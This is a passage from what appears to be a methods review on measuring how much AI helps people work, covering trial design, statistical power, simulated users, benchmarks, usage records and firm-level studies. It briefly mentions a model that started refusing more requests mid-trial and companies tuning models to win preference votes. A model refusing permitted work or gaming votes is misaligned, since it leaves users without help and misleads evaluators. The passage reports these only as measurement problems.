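Measuring time was difficult too, because some programmers worked on something else while an AI agent ran. Suppose a task takes 40 minutes without AI, and an agent takes an hour but needs only ten minutes of the programmer's attention. The task appears to take 50% longer with AI if the programmer records the full hour, but 75% less time if they record ten minutes. The second figure may overstate the benefit if the programmer also loses time switching between tasks. Whether the bias favors AI therefore depends on what each person writes down. An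 evaluator could avoid the problem by measuring everything a person completes in a week, but weekly output varies a lot and people may choose different work when they have AI.

METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay. Another option is to assign each programmer to work either with AI or without it for the whole trial. Programmers would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but more reason to refuse to join, since they could lose AI for the whole trial. This design has less statistical power because it no longer compares the same programmer's work with and without AI.

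### Secret use of AI and changing models

People in the control group may agree to work without AI and then use it anyway. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) tracked when participants left the task's web page and whether their text then grew suddenly. It found direct evidence of possible AI use for 6% of the control group and suspicious jumps in length for another 7%. Some people in the AI group also ignored the AI, so the share of people using AI differed between the groups by about 70 percentage points instead of 100.

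A smaller contrast between groups requires a larger trial. Mata, Meyer and Page (2026), in *Examining the Relationship Between Randomization Strategies and Contamination in Higher Education Interventions*, use this standard adjustment:

Detectable effect = detectable effect with full compliance / (P_t − P_c)

P_t is the share of the AI group that uses the AI, and P_c is the share of the control group that does. If P_t − P_c is 0.7, the smallest effect that the trial can reliably detect grows by a factor of 1/0.7, or 1.43. Restoring the original power takes about twice as many people, or about 356 per group instead of 174.

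Mata and colleagues planned a trial of a chatbot that sent messages to students on a university chemistry course. They worried that students would share the messages with classmates in the control group. A survey suggested that this might affect 10% to 30% of that group. At 30%, the smallest detectable effect would rise from 0.13 to 0.19 standard deviations. Assigning whole laboratory classes to one condition would limit sharing but raise the figure to 0.25, because students in the same class tend to have similar results and so provide less independent information. The researchers decided to keep assigning individuals.

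More participants make the estimate more precise but don't stop secret AI use from shrinking it. The evaluator can divide the measured effect by 0.7 to estimate the effect on people whose use of AI depended on their group. This works only if being in the AI group affects results solely through AI use. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends using the comparison between the assigned groups as the main result and such an estimate as a check.

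Preventing AI use in the control group is better where it is practical. Hong and colleagues supplied the laptops and blocked AI tools on both the devices and the network. In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in their control group admitted to occasionally using AI, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. Online evaluators have much less control. Some practitioners in Paskov and colleagues' study suggested an amnesty after the trial, when participants could admit to using AI without losing their pay. These admissions help estimate P_c, but excluding the participants who made them could make uplift look too small. People who cheat may be the ones who found the task hardest, and removing them would leave a control group that is stronger than the AI group.

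Performance bonuses make participants try harder, but they also give the control group a reason to cheat by using AI. Evaluators could pay partly by the hour and partly for results, and explain in advance how they will check for AI use.

The model may also change during a trial. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a nominally unchanged model had started refusing more requests. If the company improves the model halfway through, the result will overstate the old version's ability and understate the new one's. If the company makes it refuse more requests, the errors go the other way. The problem is worse when the evaluator tests one group in March and another in June, because the change may look like a difference between the groups.

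Hong and colleagues let participants use new models as they came out. GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before, so neither could have made much difference to eight weeks of work. Their trial shows the effect of having the latest models that summer rather than the effect of any one model. To measure one model, the evaluator needs a downloadable model or a promise from the company to keep one version unchanged.

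Research on people also needs time for ethics review. A review board usually checks the risks, the payment and what participants are told before they consent. The guidelines for AI trials recommend telling participants that the researchers will record their conversations with the AI, and offering the control group access to the AI afterwards. Consent also limits what an evaluator can do about refusals, because participants must know that they may have to work without AI and must be free to leave. In the biology trial, 25 of the 153 participants left early or missed too many sessions. Hong and colleagues kept them in the main analysis and counted them as not completing the tasks.

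### Whether to seek statistical power

Researchers disagree about how much these calculations should matter for small studies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out 33 guidelines, one of which is to use a p-value threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05 for new claims about AI's effects. Its reasons are that early studies set precedents and that researchers can keep reanalysing the same data until something looks significant. The stricter threshold raises z_a from 1.96 to 2.81, so a trial needs about 70% more people. For example, detecting an effect of 0.3 takes 296 people per group instead of 174. The gain from AI in CentaurEval (p = 0.007) would not meet this threshold, nor would the slowdown in METR's first trial.

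Under the guidelines, researchers treat p-values as a scale of evidence and also report effect sizes and intervals, so a result that misses the threshold isn't worthless. Direct replications may use a looser threshold. Nobody has yet tested whether following all 33 guidelines improves research, and the paper acknowledges that some teams may find them demanding. A small university group could probably register its plans in advance and publish its data, but might not be able to recruit 600 participants.

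*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a December 2025 paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that formal hypothesis tests don't make sense in these studies because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. It recommends that researchers instead watch participants closely and record each mistake. While preparing their study, the researchers saw a version of ChatGPT tell volunteers to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. A pass rate would not have revealed this error, which a developer could act on after seeing it only a few times.

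The approach is much weaker as evidence that AI helps. In the study, three of the five people with AI completed the procedure at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. Variation between people is also a reason to recruit more of them. If the true success rates were 60% and 20%, about 20 to 25 people per group would be enough for 80% power.

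The paper suggests its own minimum of 100 people in the AI group, based on how persistent a dangerous user might be. Someone with a 1% chance of giving up after each failure would make about 100 attempts on average, so even a 1% chance of success per attempt matters. But if each person in the group has a 1% chance of success, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 will succeed. An evaluator would need about 300 people for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

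Detailed observation can also add to statistical evidence. Hong and colleagues divided their tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of them, more people in the AI group completed the step. The 22 comparisons are not independent, because someone who reaches a late step has usually completed the earlier ones, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems. Still, recording how far each person got provides more information than recording only whether they finished, especially when very few people finish.

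### Ways to reduce the cost

Comparing two models, as METR's pilot did, lets everyone work with AI. It also removes the most obvious reason to cheat, though people given the weaker model might still use a better one. But the difference between two models is usually smaller than the difference between AI and no AI. If AI improves results by 0.6 standard deviations and one model beats another by 0.1, comparing the models takes 36 times as many people as comparing AI with no AI. The design is therefore most practical when the older model is much weaker. Errors also accumulate when an evaluator adds several such comparisons. If each of four comparisons has a standard error of 2 points, their sum has a standard error of 4.

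Shared platforms would help most with fixed costs. The practitioners in the study by Paskov and colleagues proposed common libraries of tasks, and METR suggests that AI companies pool their funding. Laboratories could also share a control group. Five separate trials, each able to detect an effect of 0.3, need 1,740 people in total. Five AI groups sharing one control group need 1,044, or 40% fewer. However, if that control group happens to be weak, all five models will look better than they are. The groups also have to take part at about the same time, because people's skills and the search tools they use change. Developers might train models on public tasks, so the organizers would need to keep some of the library private.

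Crowdworkers cost much less than professionals. At $15 an hour, the comparison of two similar models would cost about $190,000. If secret use of other AI doubled the number of people needed, the cost would rise to about $380,000, a fifth of the cost with participants paid $150 an hour. For everyday questions, crowdworkers may be quite similar to the AI's users. But crowdworkers are a poor substitute for experienced programmers or doctors, and recruiting more of them would make the result more precise without making it apply to those professions.

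The tiered testing that Kulveit and colleagues propose saves money by running solo tests and simulated users before recruiting real participants. METR proposes trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies run on each new model, but only where a company could still tighten a model's safeguards after release. The Los Alamos paper suggests running large studies to find where AI helps people, then building benchmarks around those points. All of these plans depend on the cheap tests predicting the results of the expensive ones. A screen based on solo scores could reject a model that is less accurate alone but works better with people, so evaluators should send a few low-scoring models through to the human trial to check the screen.

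A sequential design saves money by letting the evaluator stop early when the answer is clear. The evaluator has to plan the checks in advance, because testing the data five times at the 5% threshold raises the chance of a false alarm to about 14%. The evaluator can correct for this by using a threshold of about 1.6% at each check. The trial must then allow for about 23% more people in case it runs to the end, or 1,930 per group instead of 1,570 for two similar models. If the true difference were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the trial would have nearly a two-thirds chance of stopping at the first check, after about 390 people per group. If the models were almost equally helpful, it would usually run to the end, unless the evaluator had also set a rule for stopping once a useful difference became unlikely.

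## Language models standing in for the human partner

Evaluators often avoid the cost of human trials by using a simulated user, a language model that plays the human partner. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) spent about $5 to $7 on each conversation between a person and an AI, and about ten cents on each simulated one.

### Ways to build a simulated user

The simplest way to make a language model stand in for a human partner is to instruct it to act like one. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) gave a model a goal from a real conversation, such as rewriting a text concisely, and told it to play a human user who avoids giving too much detail. Other versions used a real user's opening message or added a trait, such as impatience, to the instructions.

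Dou and colleagues used more detailed instructions. GPT-4o read each participant's real conversation and wrote a profile of what the person knew, how long their messages were and how they gave feedback. Another copy of the model then used the profile to play that person.

A developer can also fine-tune a model on real users' messages. For ChatBench, Chang and colleagues split each conversation into several training examples. If a participant sent three messages, the model learned to write the first from the exam question, and the second and third from the conversation so far. It then learned to choose the participant's final answer, even if it was wrong.

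In the last approach, the evaluator gives the human's job to a weaker model, without trying to make it imitate a person, and measures how much a stronger model helps it.

### CentaurBench

*CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) took this last approach with seven tasks based on real work. Each tested model did every task in two ways. In automation mode, it produced the finished work. In augmentation mode, it wrote guidance for a weaker worker model, which then produced the work. Every tested model guided the same worker, which also did the tasks without guidance. A panel of language models compared pairs of results, with their sources hidden, using criteria written for each task. The researchers repeated the whole procedure ten times.

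The two rankings were only modestly correlated, and the best model in automation mode also came first in augmentation mode on only two of the seven tasks. The two abilities could still be related, because if ten models had competed and the rankings were unrelated, the automation winner would have come first in augmentation mode on fewer than one of the seven tasks on average.

More surprisingly, guidance often made the work worse. On three tasks, the worker ranked higher alone than with any assistant, and on average only one model's guidance was better than none. A strong model may write advice that it could follow but a weaker model can't.

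CentaurBench tests almost exactly what a company needs to know if it wants a strong model to direct cheaper ones. Whether the worker model resembles a person is much less clear. A person can ask what the advice means or add something that neither model knows, such as what the client disliked last time. People can also ignore advice, even when it is good, as the doctors in the skin disease study did. These differences could make the guidance look more or less useful than it would be to people. Researchers could check by giving the same fixed texts to human workers and seeing whether the assistants rank in the same order.

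The judges are another possible source of error. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, checked 33 ways of using models as judges against workers' own ratings of AI output. Most had some success at ordering pairs of responses correctly, but a simple statistical method based only on the words in each response did nearly as well as the best judge. Judges that ordered responses well also did not necessarily get the average scores right. CentaurBench relies on ordering, which is the safer choice, but its rankings don't show how much better one assistant was than another.

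### Tests against real people

Chang and colleagues tested their simulated user on 159 ChatBench questions left out of its training. The table shows the errors, in percentage points, of three ways of predicting how often real users with AI would get each question right.

| Prediction from | Correlation, GPT-4o | Correlation, Llama | Average error, GPT-4o | Average error, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
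| AI alone, full replies | 0.49 | 0.61 | 20 | 20 |
| Simulated user, instructions only | 0.41 | 0.39 | 19 | 23 |
| Simulated user, fine-tuned | 0.63 | 0.65 | 15 | 17 |

A simulated user given only instructions predicted which questions people would get right less well than the AI's solo score did. It rarely reproduced human mistakes, so it greatly overestimated the teams' accuracy. Fine-tuning corrected much of this, but with Llama, the simulated user's correlation with human results was still only slightly better than the solo score's.

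Some of the remaining error comes from the human data. If people's true accuracy on a question is 70% and only ten people answered it, chance alone would shift the measured accuracy by about 12 points on average. However, the test questions covered the same subjects and AI models as the training data, and an evaluator would usually want to test a new model, which may be harder to predict.

SimulatorArena contains 909 conversations in which 107 people used one of nine models for help with mathematics problems or with writing a document. Dou and colleagues had language models play the user in similar conversations, and GPT-4o then rated the assistants. They compared these ratings with the participants' own, averaged within 27 groups for each task, such as one model at one difficulty level. When the simulated user had only basic instructions, the rank correlation was 0.61 in mathematics and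 0.55 in writing. Giving the simulated user a profile raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), ratings from trained simulators also matched these participants' ratings better than ratings from simulators given only instructions.

These correlations may overstate how well simulation can rank good assistants. In the writing task, people rated all the models similarly except two weak ones from Microsoft's Phi-3 family, so a method that only ranked those two below the rest could achieve a fairly high correlation. The profiles also came from the conversations that the simulated users were supposed to reproduce. To simulate a new group, such as nurses, an evaluator would first have to record nurses using an AI.

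### Simulated customers

The largest comparison used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles requests from airline and shop customers by looking up and changing records. A language model normally plays the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who played the customer in the same 165 tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models playing the customer, reaching 77.8%.

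Simulated success rates can also be about right on average but wrong for particular tasks. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 of the shop tasks, three at each of six levels of simulated success from 0% to 100%. The simulated average was 50%, and the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with people in the United States. But the gaps at the six levels averaged 15.1 points. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it always failed with the simulated customer, and with only 39.0% on tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time in simulation.

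Part of the gap on the hardest tasks may be luck, because the researchers set each level from only five simulated runs. An agent with a 20% chance of success will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. Luck doesn't explain why the simulation overestimated performance on the moderately difficult tasks.

The error also varied with the customer's dialect. The average gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the latter group. A company that tested only with simulated customers could miss that its agent serves some people worse than others.

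The choice of simulator also affects the score. On the full set of shop tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. If a developer changed both the agent and the simulated customer, a nine-point improvement might come entirely from the new customer.

### How simulated users differ from people

In each row of this table, the simulated user is GPT-4o with basic instructions and no profile. The first row comes from Dou and colleagues, and the others come from Zhou and colleagues.

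| Behaviour | People | Simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Average message in mathematics tutoring | 16 words | 90 words |
| Short messages to customer service | 29% | 1% |
| Polite messages | 15% | 49% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 7% | 15% |
| Messages that switch to another approach | 8% | 19% |

Simulated customers also tend to give their full name, email address and order number all at once, while a real customer may give only a first name. Real customers complain when the agent makes a mistake, whereas simulated ones often politely suggest something else. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulation gives the agent an "easy mode".

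It is easier to make a simulated user less polite than less knowledgeable. A model told to play a student who doesn't understand fractions still has its knowledge of fractions, so it may write a question too precise for such a student. A simulated patient may likewise mention the one symptom that matters because the model has the medical knowledge to identify it. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, real users often left such details out, and simulated patients did not predict those users' failures.

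Kulveit and colleagues add that simulated users probably show too little fatigue, emotion and cognitive bias, and vary less than real people do. Underestimating this variation can lead researchers to plan a human trial that is too small. Suppose an AI adds 4.5 points to people's scores, which have a standard deviation of 15. A trial then needs 174 people per group for 80% power, but if simulated scores have a standard deviation of only 10, the same calculation gives 78 per group.

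Better instructions may not solve these problems. Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulated customer's instructions based on their findings and tested them on 50 tasks. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall score for resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They also found that more capable models were not reliably more realistic users.

### What a successful test allows

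*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) explains why matching real people well on one set of tasks doesn't justify using a simulated user in place of people on the next set. The paper is about behavioural experiments, but the same reasoning applies to tests of AI assistance.

Simply replacing people with a model gives valid results under two conditions. The model must not have been trained on the test material, or its success on that material will overstate how well it predicts new cases. Its errors must also not bias the researcher's estimate.

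A simulated user measures the differences between assistants correctly only if its error is the same with each one. If it overstates team accuracy by 8 points with every assistant, the differences will still be right, but if it adds 8 points with one assistant and 2 with another, the measured difference between those two will be off by 6 points. This could easily happen if one assistant asks more questions, because a simulated user answers them all patiently and a person may not. To confirm that the errors are equal, the evaluator needs the human results with both assistants that the simulation was meant to replace.

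Highly accurate labels from a model can also produce misleading estimates. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model's labels were 90% accurate but the resulting 95% intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. They also cite a study of 156 published experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found with people, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant with people. A simulated trial that finds uplift is therefore weak evidence that people would benefit.

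### Correcting a simulation with a human sample

Hullman and colleagues favour combining a small human sample with a large simulated one for research meant to test a specific claim. One method, called prediction-powered inference, uses this formula:

Estimate = H̄ − λ(S̄₁ − S̄₂)

H̄ is the average result of the real people, S̄₁ is the average simulated result for those same people and tasks, and S̄₂ is the average simulated result for a much larger set. The number λ sets how much weight the simulation gets.

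Suppose 100 people working with an AI score 62 on average. The simulation predicts 71 for the same people and tasks, and 74 for 10,000 others drawn from the same population. The simulation is therefore 9 points too high for the 100 people, but the gap between its two averages suggests that they got slightly harder cases than usual. With λ = 1, the estimate is 62 − (71 − 74) = 65, which equals the larger sample's simulated average minus the 9-point error (74 − 9).

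Full weight is too much if the simulation predicts individual results poorly. When real and simulated scores vary by the same amount and the simulated sample is very large, the best λ is the correlation ρ between them. With ρ = 0.65, the estimate is 62 + 0.65 × 3, or about 64. The combined sample is then as precise as this many people:

Effective sample size = n/(1 − ρ²)

In the example, 100 people become worth about 173. They would be worth only 114 if ρ were 0.35, and 526 if it were 0.9. The relevant correlation is for individual results, which are harder to predict than the averages for whole questions in ChatBench or for groups of conversations in SimulatorArena.

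In practice, the gains have been small. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas in which adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones gave no more precision than 11,275 human decisions would have. In two large social surveys, the gain was at most 14%. Lyu and Thompson also found little or no gain when they combined model judgments with workers' ratings.

The correction is still worthwhile when people are expensive. If each participant costs $600, as in the earlier example of programmers working for four hours, a 13% gain on a sample of 100 is worth about $7,800. But the evaluator must recruit enough participants from the population of interest to estimate the simulation's error. That sample may already be large enough to answer the question without simulation.

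### Training assistants on simulated users

Developers also use simulated users to train assistants. Ordinary training often rewards each reply on its own, which can favour a confident answer over a useful question. *CollabLLM* (2025) describes a method that simulates how the conversation might continue after each reply and rewards replies that lead to a better result. In a study with 201 people, a model trained this way increased user satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%.

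Whether such training works may depend on the simulated user. Suh and colleagues trained copies of a small assistant with different simulated users and kept everything else the same. They then had 283 people compare the assistants. The assistant trained with a role-playing model won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained version, so people detected no improvement. The one trained with a model fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58.1%.

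The role-playing model seemed to work during training, because the assistant's scores with it kept rising. But the assistant did worse when the researchers paired it with the fine-tuned simulated user. This suggests that developers can get an inexpensive warning of misleading scores by training with one simulated user and testing with another. However, both win rates measure people's preferences, not uplift.

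Zhou and colleagues found that four models fine-tuned to imitate users or people resembled real customers less than the best general-purpose models did. One sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent. The researchers think these models had trouble following detailed instructions. Fine-tuned models may therefore suit open conversation better than tasks that require the user to play a specific role.

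### ImpactBench

Some evaluators use simulation to study effects that would take months to measure in people. MIT's *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models behave in ways expected to help or harm users' health, learning, relationships and independence. Each of its 809 measures describes a desirable or undesirable behaviour.

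In one example, a simulated learner asks the AI to choose between a design course and a programming course, presses for a direct answer and, at a set point, mentions that enrolment closes soon. A judge model then assesses whether the AI still invited the learner to weigh the options. Each of the 809 measures has three such scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. With ten models, that makes 48,540 conversations (809 × 3 × 2 × 10) of up to six exchanges each.

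Models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of tests and avoided the undesirable ones in 53.1%. They did worst on learning and skill development, where they avoided the undesirable behaviours only 16.3% of the time. Experts who reviewed a sample agreed with the judge in 83.3% of cases.

The simulated user had instructions to provoke failures, so the 53.1% figure does not estimate how often models behave well in everyday use. Reviewers thought the simulated user put significant or extreme pressure on the AI in 61 of 86 conversations. They rated 70 of the 86 as somewhat or very realistic, but they judged only how the conversations read and did not compare them with those of real users. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user and GPT-5.6 Luna was the judge, and both were among the ten models tested. The researchers could check whether this overlap affects the results by repeating part of the test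 with different models in those roles.

ImpactBench also measures how the AI behaves, not how much real students learn from it. Its scores depend on other research showing that, for example, guiding someone's reasoning teaches more than supplying the answer. ImpactBench can show that one model supplies answers more often than another, which is useful to a school choosing between them, but a trial with pupils would still be needed to measure how much that difference affects their learning.

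### When to rely on simulation

Simulation is most reliable for finding faults that a developer can confirm by reading the transcript. If an agent asks for an order number three times after a simulated customer gave it, the developer can fix the problem even if few real customers would have the patience to keep answering. A successful conversation is less informative, since the agent may have succeeded only because the simulated customer's messages were unusually complete and polite.

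Researchers can also use simulated users to rule out an assistant that is much worse than the others, or to find confusing instructions before a human trial begins. Simulated users are less useful for deciding how difficult the trial's tasks should be, because a simulated novice has knowledge that a real one lacks. They also can't establish the size of uplift or rank assistants of similar quality unless researchers check them against human results.

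As a compromise, Zhou and colleagues suggest that evaluators run every task with simulated users and then have people complete a smaller set that covers each subject and includes both easy and hard tasks. Evaluators would report whether the assistants ranked in the same order both times. If the rankings differ, a company choosing an assistant for its staff should give more weight to the human results, as long as the human sample was large enough to tell the assistants apart.

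## Evidence from systems in everyday use

Millions of people already work with AI, and the companies whose products they use keep records of that use. An analyst with access to these records doesn't have to recruit anyone or invent tasks, and can study people who have real deadlines and customers. But people decide whether to use AI, which tasks to give it and when to stop, so the analyst can rarely tell from the records what they would have achieved without it.

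### What usage records count

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports by Anthropic on how people use its model Claude. Anthropic's software sorts conversations into five types, which the company groups under automation or augmentation. The table shows each type's share in February 2026, taken from the copy of Anthropic's figures in Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026). Long-standing users are those who had signed up at least six months earlier.

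| Type | Group | What the user does | Newer users | Long-standing users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | Hands over a whole task | 38.1% | 29.4% |
| Feedback loop | Automation | Hands over a task, then sends corrections | 11.7% | 12.1% |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | Develops the work together with Claude | 24.5% | 28.2% |
| Validation | Augmentation | Asks Claude to check existing work | 4.4% | 5.6% |
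| Learning | Augmentation | Asks for an explanation | 21.3% | 24.7% |

Augmentation therefore made up 50.2% of newer users' conversations and 58.5% of long-standing users'. Among all users of the Claude website, the share was 53%, up from 52% in November 2025, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Businesses that connect their own software to Claude automate more. In an earlier index report, Anthropic classified 77% of their use as automation, though Anthropic (2026) found that this share had fallen sharply by February.

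None of these shares measures uplift, because the records contain no results from people working without AI. For example, a single instruction to translate a contract would count as automation even if it saved the user three hours. Twenty messages that failed to fix a spreadsheet could count as augmentation, although the user would have been better off without Claude.

The shares of augmentation and automation also depend on the product. Anthropic (2026) reported in June that a typical blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in its chat products but a single instruction in Claude Code, which can work alone for long periods. Suppose 50 of 100 conversations on the website are augmentation, and 20 of the automated ones move to Claude Code. Augmentation's share on the website then rises from 50% to 62.5% (50 of 80), even though nobody has changed how they work.

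Usage records can cover a much longer period than a laboratory study can. In Anthropic's data on Claude, long-standing users succeeded in 73.1% of conversations and newer users in 66.7%. A gap of about 4 percentage points remained when Anthropic compared people doing the same kind of task with the same model in the same country. This may mean that people learn to use Claude better, but Claude judged which conversations succeeded, and people who get poor results may stop using it. For example, if 60 of 100 new users succeed 75% of the time and the other 40 succeed 55% of the time, the average is 67%. If half of the weaker group leaves, the average rises to 70% even if no one improves.

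Surveys have the same problem. Of about 9,700 Claude users whose answers Anthropic linked to their usage, 86% reported that AI made them faster and 69% that it improved the quality of their work. Anthropic left out people with fewer than five recent sessions, who may have found Claude less useful. Reported speed may also exaggerate the benefit. In a METR (2026) survey, technical workers reported median gains of 3x in speed but only 1.4x to 2x in the value of their work.

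### Votes and live product tests

Preference arenas such as Chatbot Arena compare models more directly. A user types a request, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The organizers convert the votes into Elo ratings, where a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of its comparisons. Because users write their own questions, the questions are more varied than those in most benchmarks.

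A vote shows which reply someone preferred, but not whether it helped them do anything. Suppose model Q answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and model P answers only 80 of those 90 correctly and none of the others. In five of the ten cases where only Q is right, voters notice P's mistake and vote for Q. On the other 95 questions, voters see no difference in accuracy, and 60% prefer P's friendlier style. P wins 57 votes to 43 and gets a rating about 50 points higher, although Q is more accurate. In 2024 Chatbot Arena introduced rankings adjusted for length and formatting because both influence votes. Such adjustments can't correct for mistakes that voters miss, and companies can also tune their models to win votes.

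In a randomized product test, often called an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to different versions of a product and compares what they do. The users need no payment, so the test can be very large. Detecting a difference of 0.01 standard deviations takes about 157,000 people per group, according to the sample-size formula for trials. That is impractical in a laboratory but easy for a product with millions of users.

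The difficulty is choosing what to measure. If people send more messages with the new version, they may be getting more done, or they may need more attempts to get a usable answer. RealHumanEval showed that how often programmers accept suggestions is also a poor guide. A company could measure performance better by checking whether accepted code is still in use a month later, or whether a customer had to ask for help again.

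Random assignment makes the comparison between versions fair, but only for people who already use the product. An arena's voters are also volunteers. Like METR's pilot with two models, both methods normally compare one AI with another, so they don't measure uplift.

### Advertisements in a real market

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) had people make advertisements for a think tank's annual report, then tested the advertisements on real customers. In October 2024 they randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI agent based on GPT-4o. Each pair shared an online workspace called Pairit for 40 minutes. The agent could write text, choose or generate images and send messages, but it could not submit the finished advertisements. Participants learned only afterwards whether their partner was a person.

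People with an AI partner produced 50% more advertisements per person than people with a human partner, but their teams produced fewer. The totals imply about 5.8 advertisements for a person with AI and 7.7 for two people, or about 3.8 each. Nobody worked alone, so the 50% does not measure uplift over working without a partner. The two people shared one workspace and both had to approve each advertisement, which may have slowed them down. Someone working alone might also have made 5.8.

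Other people then rated the advertisements on seven-point scales. The text from human-AI teams scored 0.33 points higher, and their images scored 0.13 points lower. These teams' advertisements were also more alike, which an evaluator would miss by scoring each one separately.

Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on X, where they received 4.9 million views and 7,546 clicks. Each extra point for text quality was associated with a click rate 0.007 percentage points higher. At that rate, the human-AI teams' advantage in text would add about 23 clicks per million views to a baseline of roughly 1,530. Better images lowered the cost per click, which favoured the human pairs. After accounting for the ratings, the researchers detected no difference between the types of team in clicks or cost per click.

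The raters had also said how likely they were to click on each advertisement. Among advertisements with the same text and image ratings, these answers did not predict real clicks. A laboratory study that collected only ratings would have missed this, and could not have shown how little the difference in text quality mattered.

The market test has its own selection problem, because X's software determines who sees each advertisement. The experiment has one too, because Ju and Aral excluded 83 human pairs in which one partner dropped out, and an AI partner never drops out. An employer who paired people would have to account for the work lost when someone dropped out, so the exclusion may make human pairs look better than they would in practice.

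### Firms that adopt AI at different times

An advertisement is finished once the team submits it, but in most companies other people still have to check, combine and release the work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) follows software through these later stages. Its records come from Jellyfish, which analyses engineering teams' work, and cover 300 million events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026.

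Firms adopted AI at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had it with those that did not yet have it. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts one change from another:

Effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before)

Suppose adopting firms go from 100 code submissions a week to 130, while other firms go from 100 to 107 over the same period. The estimated effect is 30 − 7 = 23 submissions a week. The subtraction removes permanent differences between firms and changes that affect all of them, such as a holiday. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's 15% figure for customer support agents comes from a similar comparison, which was possible because agents got the software at different times.

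The estimate is right only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because security checks and legal approval take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that have little to do with growth. But a firm might hurry to adopt AI just as it starts a large project, in which case its output would have risen anyway.

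The table separates assistants, which suggest code as someone types or answer questions, from agents, which can complete long tasks with little supervision.

| Measure | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Saved changes (commits) | +9% | +20% |
| Submissions for review (pull requests) | +5% | +23% |
| Finished issues | Small, could be chance | Small, could be chance; at most about +12% |

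All three coding gains were statistically significant for agents, but only the rise in commits was significant for assistants. With agents, the number of finished issues (fixes or features that the firm has put into use) may have risen by several per cent, but less than the amount of code. Issues did not seem to have become larger, so their size probably does not explain the gap.

Code review was the bottleneck. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of submissions needed changes. Suppose a firm can write 100 changes a week and review 100. If AI lets it write 130, it still releases 100, and the backlog grows by 30 a week. If each review also takes 10% longer, the firm releases only about 91.

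A test that ends when the code passes leaves out the extra time spent on review. Suppose a task takes a programmer 60 minutes and a reviewer 20 without AI, but 40 and 35 with it. The programmer saves a third of the time, but the firm saves only 5 minutes out of 80, or about 6%. Evaluators could correct this by counting the reviewer's minutes in L, the human time in the production function.

The bottleneck may not last, since firms can hire reviewers or use AI to review code. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude said the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles around it. A test of individual workers can't capture that change. However, customers who agree to an interview may be unusually satisfied, and Chen and Stratton's firms may not be typical either, since they had all chosen to pay for software that measures their engineers.

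### A whole research organization

Few companies use AI as heavily as the ones that develop it. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks examining how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. Because people and AI at the company develop new models together, the scores those models get on their own measure what people and AI produced jointly.

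METR's main estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the figures behind it:

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times |
| Values that would not surprise METR | 1.3 to 3 times |
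| Anthropic's combined benchmark index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

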